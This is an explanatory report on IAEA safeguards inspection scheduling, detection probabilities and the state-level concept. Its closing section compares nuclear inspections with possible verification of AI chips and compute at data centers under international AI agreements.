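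They call safeguards effective if the country's best strategy is to obey the rules, and efficient if they achieve this at the lowest cost. If the detection probability is P, the country does better by obeying when the loss from getting caught is more than (1 − P)/P times the gain from violating undetected. That multiple is about 2.4 when P is 29% and about 0.56 when P is 64%. This condition could be used to work out how many visits are enough, but Avenhaus and Krieger wrote in 2010 that nobody had estimated these gains and losses, so they used the time to detection instead.

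### When inspectors miss what is there

The results so far assume that inspectors who are on site during a violation always discover it, but inspectors can miss a broken seal if they check only some of the seals. If one seal is broken in a store with 100 sealed casks, inspectors who check n seals have an n% chance of finding it. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that a one-day visit allows two hours in the store and that each seal takes five minutes, which is enough time to check 24 seals. They give the chance of missing the broken seal as 24%, but by their own formula that is the chance of finding it, and the chance of missing it is 76%.

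If a visit has a 24% chance of missing a violation, one visit on a quarterly date would hold the average time to detection to 6.4 months. If the chance is 76%, the average rises to 9.8 months, and randomizing the date no longer helps. The operator's best strategy is then to start the violation right after the yearly check, and the inspector's is to always visit on the first date, because a visit this likely to miss is useful only if it comes early.

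Against an operator who reacts to visits, and with visits possible on any day, the average is

12 / (1 + k × q) months

where q is the chance that inspectors on site find the violation. In the store, k × q is the total number of seals they check in the year divided by 100. Checking 78 seals on one visit or 39 on each of two gives the same average, 6.7 months. The second trip adds only travel, unless the inspectors can't check 78 seals in one visit.

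For a violation that the operator can undo, q enters the timing formula directly. A visit succeeds only if it falls during the violation and the inspectors then find it, so

P ≈ 1 − (1 − q × d/365)^k

| Chance of detection on site | 4 visits, 30-day violation | 12 visits | Visits for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 64% | 9 |
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 17 |
| 13% | 4% | 12% | 65 |

If inspectors are half as likely to notice a violation while on site, roughly twice as many visits are needed. Missed violations also reduce the chance of detection under a fixed timetable. If only one of the 13 four-weekly visits falls during the violation, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing it on that visit, the overall chance of detection is only 50%.

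The formula also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detecting a violation. This is reasonable if inspectors draw a new sample each time, but not if the operator has hidden the violation where they never look. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator has found such a place, and that inspectors would otherwise miss nothing. Twelve visits would then have a 32% chance of detecting the violation instead of 40%, and more visits could never raise that chance above 50%.

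#### Estimating the chance on site

An inspectorate can calculate q by hand for a simple store, but this gets hard when inspectors use several instruments and the operator can tamper with items in different ways. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) simulates the inspection on a computer instead. The program draws a random sample of items, calculates how likely the instruments are to detect any defects in it, and repeats this thousands of times. The average is the estimated chance of detection.

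In the bulletin of ESARDA, the European safeguards research association, they describe testing the program on a pool of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies with 96 fuel pins each. Inspectors measure 100 assemblies: 10 with an instrument that detects only a completely empty assembly, 65 with one that detects when 30% of the pins are missing, and 25 with one that can detect a single missing pin. The operator wants 8 kg of plutonium and can take a few pins from many assemblies or many pins from a few.

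The operator does best by taking 28 pins from each of about 14 assemblies. This stays just below the 30% threshold, so 75 of the 100 measurements can't detect the removal. The chance of detection is 13.1% in the simulation and 13.2% by exact calculation. In a second example, with 318 measurements in a pool of 2,000 assemblies, the chance of detection is about 91%, but that operator follows a set plan and doesn't look for the weakest point.

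The simulation covers one group of similar items at a time, with planned extensions to whole facilities and then to countries. It doesn't deal with the timing of visits, but it provides the q used in the timing formula. The example also suggests that planners should use the q for the operator's best method of cheating. A planner who assumed that the operator would take a single pin from each of 384 assemblies would calculate a more than 98% chance of detection.

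### Other assumptions behind the schedules

The games assume that the operator will certainly cheat and will choose the best possible moment. This assumption is safe for the inspector, because a careless violator can't last longer on average against the equilibrium schedule than a careful one. It is less safe to assume that the operator wants to maximize the average time to detection, because an operator who needs only three undisturbed months doesn't care about that average.

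In the quarterly game, such an operator would start the violation after six months, when the schedule that minimizes the average time to detection leaves only a 1/6 chance of a visit in time. Avenhaus and Krieger also solved the version in which the inspector must detect the violation within three months. The best plan then gives each of the three dates a probability of 1/3, which makes the chance of timely detection 1/3 as well. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) had earlier covered violations with a critical time more generally. Maximizing the chance of timely detection seems the better objective for material that a country could quickly turn into a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger preferred to minimize the average because governments may take weeks or months to respond even to timely detection, but a slow response is not a good reason to accept late detection.

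Avenhaus and Krieger also leave out false alarms, partly because earlier work found that they change the best dates only slightly, and partly because inspectors can usually clear up a misplaced item on the spot. Quick resolution is less likely for measurements at bulk plants than for seals. If each visit had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant with twelve visits a year would have a 46% chance of at least one. *Imperfect inspection games over time* extends the one-visit game to include false alarms and missed violations. An inspectorate that plans frequent visits needs a quick way to resolve alarms, or it will spend much of its time investigating honest operators.

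Inspectors also can't come on just any day. In the European Union, separate IAEA visits add to the burden on operators who already receive Euratom's. Limiting a single visit to Euratom's quarterly dates lengthens the average time to detection from 4.4 to 5.5 months if the operator commits to the timing of a violation in advance, but makes no difference if the operator reacts to visits. Visiting only on working days does little to weaken detection of a 30-day violation, which always includes about 20 working days, but a quick violation could be completed over a weekend.

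Krieger counts about 64 possible models, depending on the inspectorate's objective, the possible dates, who can react to whom, and which errors inspectors make. An inspectorate doesn't have to solve them all, but it should first estimate how quickly an operator could carry out and undo each violation, then test its schedule against an operator who knows the rules of the random draw and sees every visit.

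## How the state-level concept directs inspection effort

Before the IAEA can choose reactors or dates at random, it has to decide how many visits to make and what chance of detection to aim for. It decides this separately for each country under the state-level concept, which means considering the country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole instead of one facility at a time. The resulting plan for a country is called its state-level approach.

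The IAEA used to set the number of visits using the Safeguards Criteria, a rulebook it wrote in the 1980s. The Criteria listed what inspectors had to do at each type of facility and how often, given the material there. They set the chance of detection at 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), inspectors concentrated on completing the list of activities because the Criteria didn't state what each one was supposed to detect.

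Australia received the first state-level approach in 2001, and by 2014 there were 53. The early ones still took most of their inspection numbers from the Criteria, with reductions for the broader conclusion. The IAEA has since tried to base the numbers on the ways each country could obtain enough material for a bomb.

### From possible routes to a yearly plan

For each country, a team of IAEA specialists called a state evaluation group lists the technically plausible routes to weapons material, a process called acquisition path analysis. The team does not analyze how the country would build a bomb or judge whether it wants one.

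The IAEA gives the example of a country that has a research reactor and a conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. The country could take declared uranium from the conversion plant, shape it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, and extract the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant. Inspectors can stop this route by detecting any of the four steps. The team therefore sets a technical objective for each step, such as detecting misuse of the reactor to irradiate undeclared targets.

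The team then estimates how long each route would take. The IAEA finalized a revised procedure for these estimates in 2024 and describes it in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant, standard times for processing one significant quantity there, and the industry, equipment and knowledge a country would need to build such a plant. For misuse of a declared plant, the team bases its estimate on that plant's technical features.

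A route that would take two years or less is "near term", one that would take two to five years is "medium term", and anything longer is "long term". Near term therefore covers both a route that would take three weeks and one that would take 23 months, although inspectors would have far less time to catch a country using the first. The IAEA partly corrects for this by also considering how sensitive the material and processes are.

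The IAEA then sets a coverage goal for each route, which is how likely it wants to be to detect someone using that route. Goals are higher for short routes and for routes that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. To meet the goal, the team sets a performance target for each technical objective. It can set higher targets for steps that inspectors can detect reliably and cheaply, and lower targets for the others.

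The team then identifies measures for each objective, finding more than one where possible so that it can compare their costs. Detecting missing spent fuel requires inspections and checks of the accounts. To detect a secret reprocessing plant, the team can choose from measures that include complementary access, environmental samples from research institutes, and a review of the country's scientific publications. The team also decides how often inspectors will visit each facility and how much they will do there. One visit can serve several objectives, and inspectors can combine trips to nearby facilities, so having many objectives for a country doesn't necessarily mean many visits.

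Several levels of managers and a committee review the finished approach before the head of the safeguards department approves it. The team then writes an annual implementation plan, which schedules the year's work. Countries are supposed to help by sending their facilities' operating programs early in the year, including the dates of inventory checks and refueling. Afterward, the IAEA assesses whether the planned activities were enough to meet the objectives, whether inspectors carried them all out, and whether they did so well enough. If an objective remains unmet, perhaps because a camera failed, the team can add another visit. It can also change the plan during the year when new information arrives.

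### Why spent fuel gets less effort

A country that wants a bomb from spent fuel has to remove the fuel from a reactor and then extract the plutonium. If it has no declared reprocessing plant, it needs a secret one, and the IAEA has a chance to detect each step. If a is the chance of detecting the removal and b is the chance of detecting the secret plant, and the two are independent, the chance of detecting at least one is

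P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the coverage goal for this route is 60%. If the IAEA has only a 20% chance of finding the plant, it needs a 50% chance of detecting the removal at the reactors, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If its chance of finding the plant rises to 50%, it needs only a 20% chance at the reactors. Better information about the rest of the country can therefore replace visits to reactors. These numbers are only an illustration, because the IAEA doesn't publish its goals or explain how it combines the steps.

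The additional protocol and the broader conclusion supply much of that information. A country that must first build a secret plant also has a longer route, so the goal itself can be lower.

The broader conclusion also allows the IAEA to leave some objectives for another year. In *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the IAEA explained that the yearly plan must pursue every objective on every plausible route in countries without the conclusion, but can pursue a selection in countries that have it, with the emphasis on material that could go directly into a bomb. A government that knew which objectives the IAEA had left out could choose a route they would have covered, so the plan is worth keeping secret, and an inspectorate that rotates its objectives should make the rotation hard to predict.

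The same reasoning justifies a much smaller cut in inspection effort at an enrichment plant. The declared plant could make highly enriched uranium itself, so the country wouldn't need a second large plant that the IAEA might discover.

In 2014, the IAEA gave a breakdown of its spending that shows the effect:

| Countries with comprehensive agreements | Share of all safeguarded material | Share of the safeguards budget |
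|---|---|---|
| 53 under integrated safeguards | 75% | about 50% |
| 54 with an additional protocol but not the broader conclusion | about 2% | about 8% |
| 55 without an additional protocol | 2% | more than 20% |

The last row includes Iran, whose enrichment plants the IAEA was inspecting intensively, so the row's figure is weak evidence of how much inspection effort an ordinary country without a protocol requires. Large stocks also take less effort per tonne to inspect, because an inspector can check a full spent fuel pool on one trip.

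### The six factors

The IAEA calls the facts that can change a country's plan state-specific factors. There are six, and it describes the list as exhaustive.

| Factor | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn | Objectives, permitted measures and the yearly plan |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | The routes and the priority of each objective |
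| Technical capabilities of the national or regional nuclear accounting authority | Savings from joint inspections or from using the authority's data |
| Whether the IAEA can use certain measures, such as mailboxes or unannounced inspections | Choice of measures, and how often and how thoroughly to inspect |
| Cooperation between the country and the IAEA | Focus, frequency and intensity of the work |
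| The IAEA's experience in the country | Choice of measures, frequency, and evaluation of results |

The experience factor includes practical problems such as power cuts that affect IAEA equipment, pond conditions that make spent fuel hard to check, and samples that leave the country late. The cooperation factor includes prompt reports from the state, as well as visas and access for inspectors. The IAEA has obligations to the state too, such as sending inspection results on time.

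The fourth factor determines whether the IAEA can carry out surprise inspections. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had arrangements for effective unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 countries, and short-notice schemes at 46 facilities in 13 countries. If a country can't support such a scheme, the IAEA has to find another way to meet the same objective.

### One invented country

Suppose a country has ten similar light-water reactors, a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, and no reprocessing plant. It has an additional protocol, and the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for it. The targets below are invented.

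The IAEA wants a 20% chance of detecting missing fuel at the ten reactors between the yearly inventory checks. Inspectors who visit the reactor with missing fuel have a 50% chance of noticing, so the IAEA has to pick four of the ten reactors at random each year (4/10 × 50% = 20%). Together with the ten inventory checks, this makes 14 visits a year.

At the enrichment plant, the target is a 50% chance of detecting either a diversion of the declared product or secret production. The operator files mailbox declarations and holds each cylinder for 14 days. The Brookhaven researchers calculated that 14 random inspections are enough for a plant of this size. The yearly inventory check brings the total to 15.

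The table changes one fact about the country at a time.

| Change | Reactor visits | Enrichment plant visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 |
| The country loses the broader conclusion | 40 | 15 |
| It starts research on reprocessing | 20 | 15 |
| It doubles the capacity of the enrichment plant | 14 | 27 |
| The plant can hold cylinders for only 11 days | 14 | 19 |
| The national authority lends inspectors a faster instrument | 13 | 15 |
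| Power cuts often disable the cameras at the reactors | 15 | 15 |

Without the broader conclusion, the reactors go back to four visits each. The IAEA would also return to the Criteria at the enrichment plant, but the example keeps the number of visits there unchanged because doubts about a secret reprocessing plant don't shorten the enrichment route.

Research on reprocessing shortens the spent fuel route, because the country is learning the step it lacked. Suppose the IAEA responds by raising the coverage goal from 60% to 75%, and still has a 50% chance of finding a secret plant. It then needs a 50% chance of detection at the reactors (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). To reach that, it must make a random visit to all ten reactors, on top of the yearly checks. That is six more visits than before, even though the reactors haven't changed and the country has done nothing wrong.

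Doubling the enrichment plant's capacity halves the time needed to make a significant quantity in secret. An operator who misused a fifth of the plant would need about 9.5 days instead of 19, and the IAEA would have to make 26 random inspections for an even chance of arriving in time. Holding cylinders for a shorter period also requires more visits, as the Brookhaven calculation showed.

The last two changes affect what inspectors can find once they arrive. The faster instrument raises their chance of noticing missing fuel to about 67%, so three random visits are enough. Unreliable cameras lower it to 40%, so the IAEA would need five visits, or it could keep four and have inspectors check more fuel on each one.

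The sizes of these changes depend on the invented targets, but their direction follows from the IAEA's method, which gives the most weight to the fuel cycle and the broader conclusion. The calculation doesn't include the country's alliances or form of government.

### Which countries have an approach

By the end of June 2024, 135 countries with comprehensive agreements had a state-level approach, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024). They held 97% of the safeguarded material in all countries with comprehensive agreements. Of the 135, 71 had the broader conclusion, 39 had an additional protocol without the conclusion, and 25 had no additional protocol. Those 25 all had small quantities protocols, so inspectors have little to do there. Two countries with nuclear weapons, which accept safeguards only at selected civil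 facilities, also had a state-level approach.

The following year, the IAEA wrote approaches for three more countries and updated twelve. If none of the three had one before, 138 countries with comprehensive agreements would have one, but the IAEA's 2025 report doesn't give a total.

The main recent change is the revised procedure, which the IAEA began developing in 2019 to make the analyses more consistent. The revision introduced the coverage goals, the performance targets and new software. By June 2025, the IAEA had used the procedure for 45 countries, all of which had the broader conclusion. It is now adapting the procedure for other countries with comprehensive agreements, and will consider the nuclear-weapon states later.

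The new method changed the number of visits very little. The expected yearly average stayed the same or fell for almost every country, and a few needed a limited increase. The IAEA noted that this was consistent with its need to stay within existing resources. The small change may mean that the old numbers were about right, or that the IAEA chose goals it could meet with those resources. Outsiders can't check the second explanation because the goals are internal. Inspection effort did shift within countries, and the IAEA considers better randomization schemes key to meeting the targets.

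### The dispute after 2012

In September 2012, the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, asked for a report on the state-level concept. Board members had so many questions about the August 2013 report that the IAEA held six technical meetings with its members the next year and then wrote a much longer report. Russia and others objected that tailored inspections could be subjective, discriminatory, and reliant on other countries' intelligence. They also questioned whether the IAEA's staff could introduce the concept without a board decision.

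The charge of subjectivity reflects a real change from the Criteria, under which two identical reactors received the same planned effort almost regardless of where they were. The effort now depends on what IAEA officials think a country could do. The IAEA answered in 2013 that the analysis is technical and doesn't consider intentions, and that the six factors include nothing political and aren't used to rate or grade countries. But one of the factors was "the nature and scope of the cooperation", which could cover almost anything. In 2014 the IAEA narrowed this to specific matters such as late reports, refused visas and access for inspectors.

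That answered much of the objection, though someone still has to judge whether a country has responded well enough to a question. The project that began in 2019 also suggests that the critics had a point, because the IAEA probably wouldn't have spent four years making its analyses more consistent if different teams had already been reaching the same results. Russian experts were among those who helped with the standard assumptions.

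The critics of using intelligence argued that governments pass on information for their own reasons and that the accused country may be unable to examine it. The IAEA replied that it had used such information since the early 1990s and that intelligence made up a very small part of all the information it received. Each year, countries sent it about 700,000 entries from their nuclear accounts and about 150 reports of refused nuclear purchases. It acknowledged that some third-party information had been accurate and some had turned out not to be credible. It said it checked all such information and raised any concern with the country first.

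The proportions show little about how much each source influences inspections, because a single tip about a hidden building can redirect inspectors more than thousands of routine entries. The stage at which the IAEA uses the tip matters more. When the IAEA listed its sources on a country's fuel cycle in 2014, it named the country's own reports, declarations by other countries, and open sources such as scientific publications, but not intelligence. By that account, a tip would lead to questions and perhaps a visit, without changing the number of routine inspections. But according to the 2013 report, evaluating all relevant information, including information from third parties, helps the IAEA develop its state-level approaches. Intelligence could therefore influence the routine effort too.

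Russia still wants a stricter rule. In the *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at this year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia's UN mission argued that the IAEA should use only information whose credibility it is prepared to defend in open debate. This would protect countries from false accusations, but it would also give governments a reason to withhold true reports if the debate might expose their sources. The IAEA says such reports have led it to follow up on incomplete declarations in several countries.

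Whether the state-level concept is discriminatory depends on what equal treatment means. If it means equal effort at equal facilities, the concept fails by design, as the example of the invented country shows. The IAEA takes it to mean applying the same process to every country with the same type of agreement. INFCIRC/153 supports this reading. Under paragraph 6, the agency is to concentrate on material that could readily go into weapons, and under paragraph 81 it must consider the character of a country's fuel cycle when planning routine inspections, so the drafters expected differences between countries. The IAEA also said that it didn't intend to shift effort from one group of countries to another.

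A country can't check whether the IAEA has treated it the same as other countries. The agency discusses the relevant parts of a country's state-level approach with that country, but it keeps the full document internal, and no country sees another country's. The standard times and goals in the revised procedure make unequal treatment less likely, but no one outside the IAEA can confirm that it hasn't happened.

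The board has not formally settled the question of authority. The IAEA says the board authorized it to carry out each safeguards agreement by approving that agreement, and that the concept adds no rights or obligations. In both reports, the IAEA asked the board only to take note of them. The IAEA's General Conference partly endorsed the concept in 2024, when it called the 2014 report "the reference point", but Russia wants the board to receive a comprehensive report and decide on it. Until then, Russia considers state-level approaches "merely an experiment conducted by the Secretariat and interested States". The European Union told the board in June that it supports the concept, and asked for more information as the IAEA develops it.

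An arrangement that covers 135 countries is hard to call an experiment. Russia's procedural point is stronger, because a board decision would give the concept clearer backing when a country disputes its plan. Seeking one would also give opponents a chance to block the concept, which may be why the IAEA has accepted weaker backing.

### How much the yearly reports should reveal

In its annual Safeguards Implementation Report, the IAEA tells its board how safeguards went. Critics complain that these reports now contain less about whether inspectors met their goals. Under the Criteria, anyone who knew the goals could understand a failure. If spent fuel had a three-month goal and inspectors came after five, they had missed it. Under a state-level approach, the IAEA compares its work with targets it set itself for that country, so a board member who learns that inspectors met every target still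 doesn't know whether the targets were demanding.

The IAEA promised in 2014 to keep reporting its performance and any difficulties. For declared facilities, it said it would still state its objectives as a chance of detection within a certain time. For hidden activities, its approach would describe the level of work only "in more general terms", understandably, because nobody can calculate the chance of finding a secret plant as precisely as the chance of picking a dummy fuel assembly. But the reduction in visits to reactors depends on the chance of finding a secret plant, which is the less certain of the two.

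The case for confidentiality is also strong. Countries give the IAEA commercial and security information on the understanding that the agency will protect it, under rules the board approved in 1997. A list of targets by country would also help countries cheat by showing which routes the IAEA watches least. Even the full yearly report isn't public. The board normally authorizes the release of only the Safeguards Statement, its background section and a summary, as the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, requested in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

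The IAEA could also publish the worldwide share of planned inspections that it carried out, the number of targets it missed for each kind of material, and the main reasons. A government planning a diversion would learn little from these totals, but other countries could see whether performance was getting worse. Because so few countries have enrichment or reprocessing plants, even a worldwide total for these plants could point to one country, so the IAEA would have to combine those figures with others before releasing them.

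## How far AI data centers resemble nuclear facilities for an inspector

No international body inspects AI data centers. The IAEA can pick reactors to inspect at random because countries have agreed to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors in, but no comparable agreement covers AI chips. As of December 2026, the existing arrangements are voluntary or national, and most concern how AI companies work rather than what is in their buildings.

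Six US companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

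AI companies already let in a few outsiders by invitation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations. An inspectorate would need rights of access that don't depend on the company's consent.

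The closest thing to a data-center inspection is a US export check. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, can send someone to a foreign data center to see whether AI chips are where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an alleged attempt to deceive inspectors on such a visit. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men set up non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during the inspection.

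### What the proposals say about visits

Most proposals for an international AI agreement include inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found on-site inspectors in seven and challenge inspections (on-demand visits to suspect sites) in six. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), an early statement of the idea, includes both, along with inspections of chip factories and a registry of chip locations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) adds cameras and monitoring devices on and around the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

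The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposes a plan for these visits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Countries would report their AI data centers and keep a registry of the chips in each. Inspectors would visit the reported sites and check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. If visits were too infrequent to catch someone moving chips, cameras and perimeter controls would monitor the chips between visits.

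In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues rely more on security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. If the chips could reveal tampering but not prevent it, they would use random inspections to check for it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker argued that inspections should often be short-notice and randomly timed, with random sampling on site.

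A few proposals also cover which sites inspectors should visit, and they differ. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters of chips, where inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks. Avellar and Grunewald would choose sites by risk and compliance history. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty largely avoids the choice, because it would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities, and at first it would give inspectors ongoing access to the chips.

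*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, gives the fullest rule for selecting sites. It uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. The paper therefore recommends continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, backed by on-site inspections. Inspectors would routinely visit "top-tier facilities" and would go to other sites when monitoring showed an anomaly or a country asked for a visit. The recommendation came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the treaty data don't measure how well remote monitoring works.

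The Uppsala team proposes that some anomalies trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because countries have avoided demanding such inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. A lottery has the same advantage, since no country has to accuse another.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. She proposes a confidential report of a data center's hardware, from the chips to the cooling systems, as the equivalent of the itemized list of nuclear material that each nuclear facility submits. She rates its feasibility as low because it requires a central body with the power to demand the reports. That is an obstacle to creating an inspectorate, but an existing inspectorate would have that power.

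### Two violations and seven conditions

Inspectors at a data center could be looking for two different violations. The owner may have moved some chips to a secret site, or may have kept them all in place but be using them for a forbidden computation, such as training a model larger than the agreement allows. The IAEA similarly looks for missing fuel assemblies and misused enrichment plants. Its methods for choosing facilities and dates depend on seven conditions.

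| Condition | Missing chips | Forbidden computation |
|---|---|---|
| A declared list of sites | Holds if countries agree to declare them | Holds less well, because one computation can use several sites |
| Countable items | Holds, if inspectors can recognize dummies | Fails; inspectors have to estimate computing time |
| A significant quantity | Holds only for a while, because the number of chips that matters keeps falling | Same problem |
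| A timeliness goal | Weeks to months | Hours to months |
| Similar facilities to draw from | Holds for small and medium sites | Holds only if the sites are also used in similar ways |
| Violations that leave traces | Holds until someone returns the chips | Fails unless equipment records the computation |
| A finding that nothing is undeclared | Not available yet | Not available yet |

#### Lists of sites and counts of chips

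Only partial lists of AI data centers exist today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, but an inspector would also need to know where the chips are. An agreement could require owners to disclose those locations.

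The list would also have to show how sites are connected. Scher and Thiergart expect that several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly train one large model, and they advise governments to track chips first and buildings second. Each reactor is a separate place where fuel might go missing, but a single forbidden computation may be spread across ten linked data centers. An inspectorate that picked one of those data centers to inspect would see only a tenth of the computation.

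Chips are as easy to count as fuel assemblies. They are whole items with serial numbers, so counting them avoids the kind of measurement error that occurs at plutonium plants. A violator would also need many chips, which makes sampling efficient. By the IAEA's formula, if 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site were dummies, inspectors who tested 230 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy.

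Reading the sticker on a piece of equipment isn't enough, as the Super Micro case suggests. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for tampered labels. A stronger check is to have a running chip prove its identity with a secret key built into it, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would protect the key from a capable government. Repairs also complicate the count. In a group of 1,056 advanced chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so inspectors should ask to see the failed ones.

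Chips can also be sent to inspectors, which would be impractical with spent fuel. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy or other office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The lottery would choose chips instead of sites, so a site with ten times as many chips would receive about ten times as many requests.

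None of this would detect a forbidden computation, because every chip would be present and genuine. The alternative is to account for computing time. The operator logs what its chips did, and inspectors verify the log and check that it leaves too little unexplained time for a violation. This resembles the material balance at a bulk plant, and in both cases a small percentage error in a large total can hide a violation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for a year, they perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. An error of 1% would be about 1.3 × 10^25, more than twelve times the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would permit.

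#### How much computing matters, and how soon

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, which reflects the physics of bombs and doesn't change as engineering improves. The usual AI equivalent is the number of operations used to train a model. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared base a prohibition on this number, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

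Some capable models have taken less than the largest of these amounts. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both close to the state of the art in late 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, so even a limit of 10^25 would have allowed both.

The table shows how long such computations take on H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

| Operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
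|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could reach 10^26 operations in under ten months. The largest AI data center in operation in September, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The smaller site needs only about 1% of that power, so inspecting only the largest data centers would miss it.

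The size at which a data center is worth watching is also falling. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If 1,000 chips are worth watching today, 37 would be in three years. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months.

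These trends create reasons both to raise and to lower a fixed limit. Epoch AI notes that regulators will have to either raise their training threshold or deal with a large number of models. But raising it would exempt models as capable as those it once covered. Baker and colleagues suggest using verification to oversee only the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defenses before others can build similar ones. An inspectorate with that aim could raise its limit as the frontier advanced. One that wanted to prevent anyone from gaining a particular AI capability would have to extend its inspections to more and smaller sites every year.

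Companies have also discussed limits based on pretraining loss instead of operations. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on this measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the discussion but saw drawbacks (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining loss doesn't capture the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. An inspector also couldn't estimate the loss from the number of chips in a building.

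A timeliness goal for missing chips could resemble the IAEA's, because the violator has to install the chips somewhere with enough power and cooling and then train the model, which would take 1,000 H100s about a month even at the lowest limit. Forbidden computation at a large declared site needs no such preparation and could be over in hours. The chance that at least one of four random visits a year would fall within a 29-day run is about 28%, and for a three-day run it is about 3%. Late detection is also less useful than it is with plutonium, because plutonium still has to be made into a weapon, while a finished model is a set of files that someone can copy and use immediately.

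#### Which data centers are alike

Random selection works best among similar facilities, and the largest data centers differ from most others. There are few of them, and any one could complete a forbidden computation quickly, so a 20% chance of inspection would be too low. Random selection suits smaller sites better. A 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Most of these probably contain few AI chips, but the figures suggest how quickly the number of sites subject to inspection would grow if the size threshold were lowered.

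To check for missing chips, an inspectorate could group sites by the number and type of chips they hold, but it would have to regroup them often. At Epoch AI's growth rate, the site with the most capacity today will have only an eighth as much as the largest site 21 months from now, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades.

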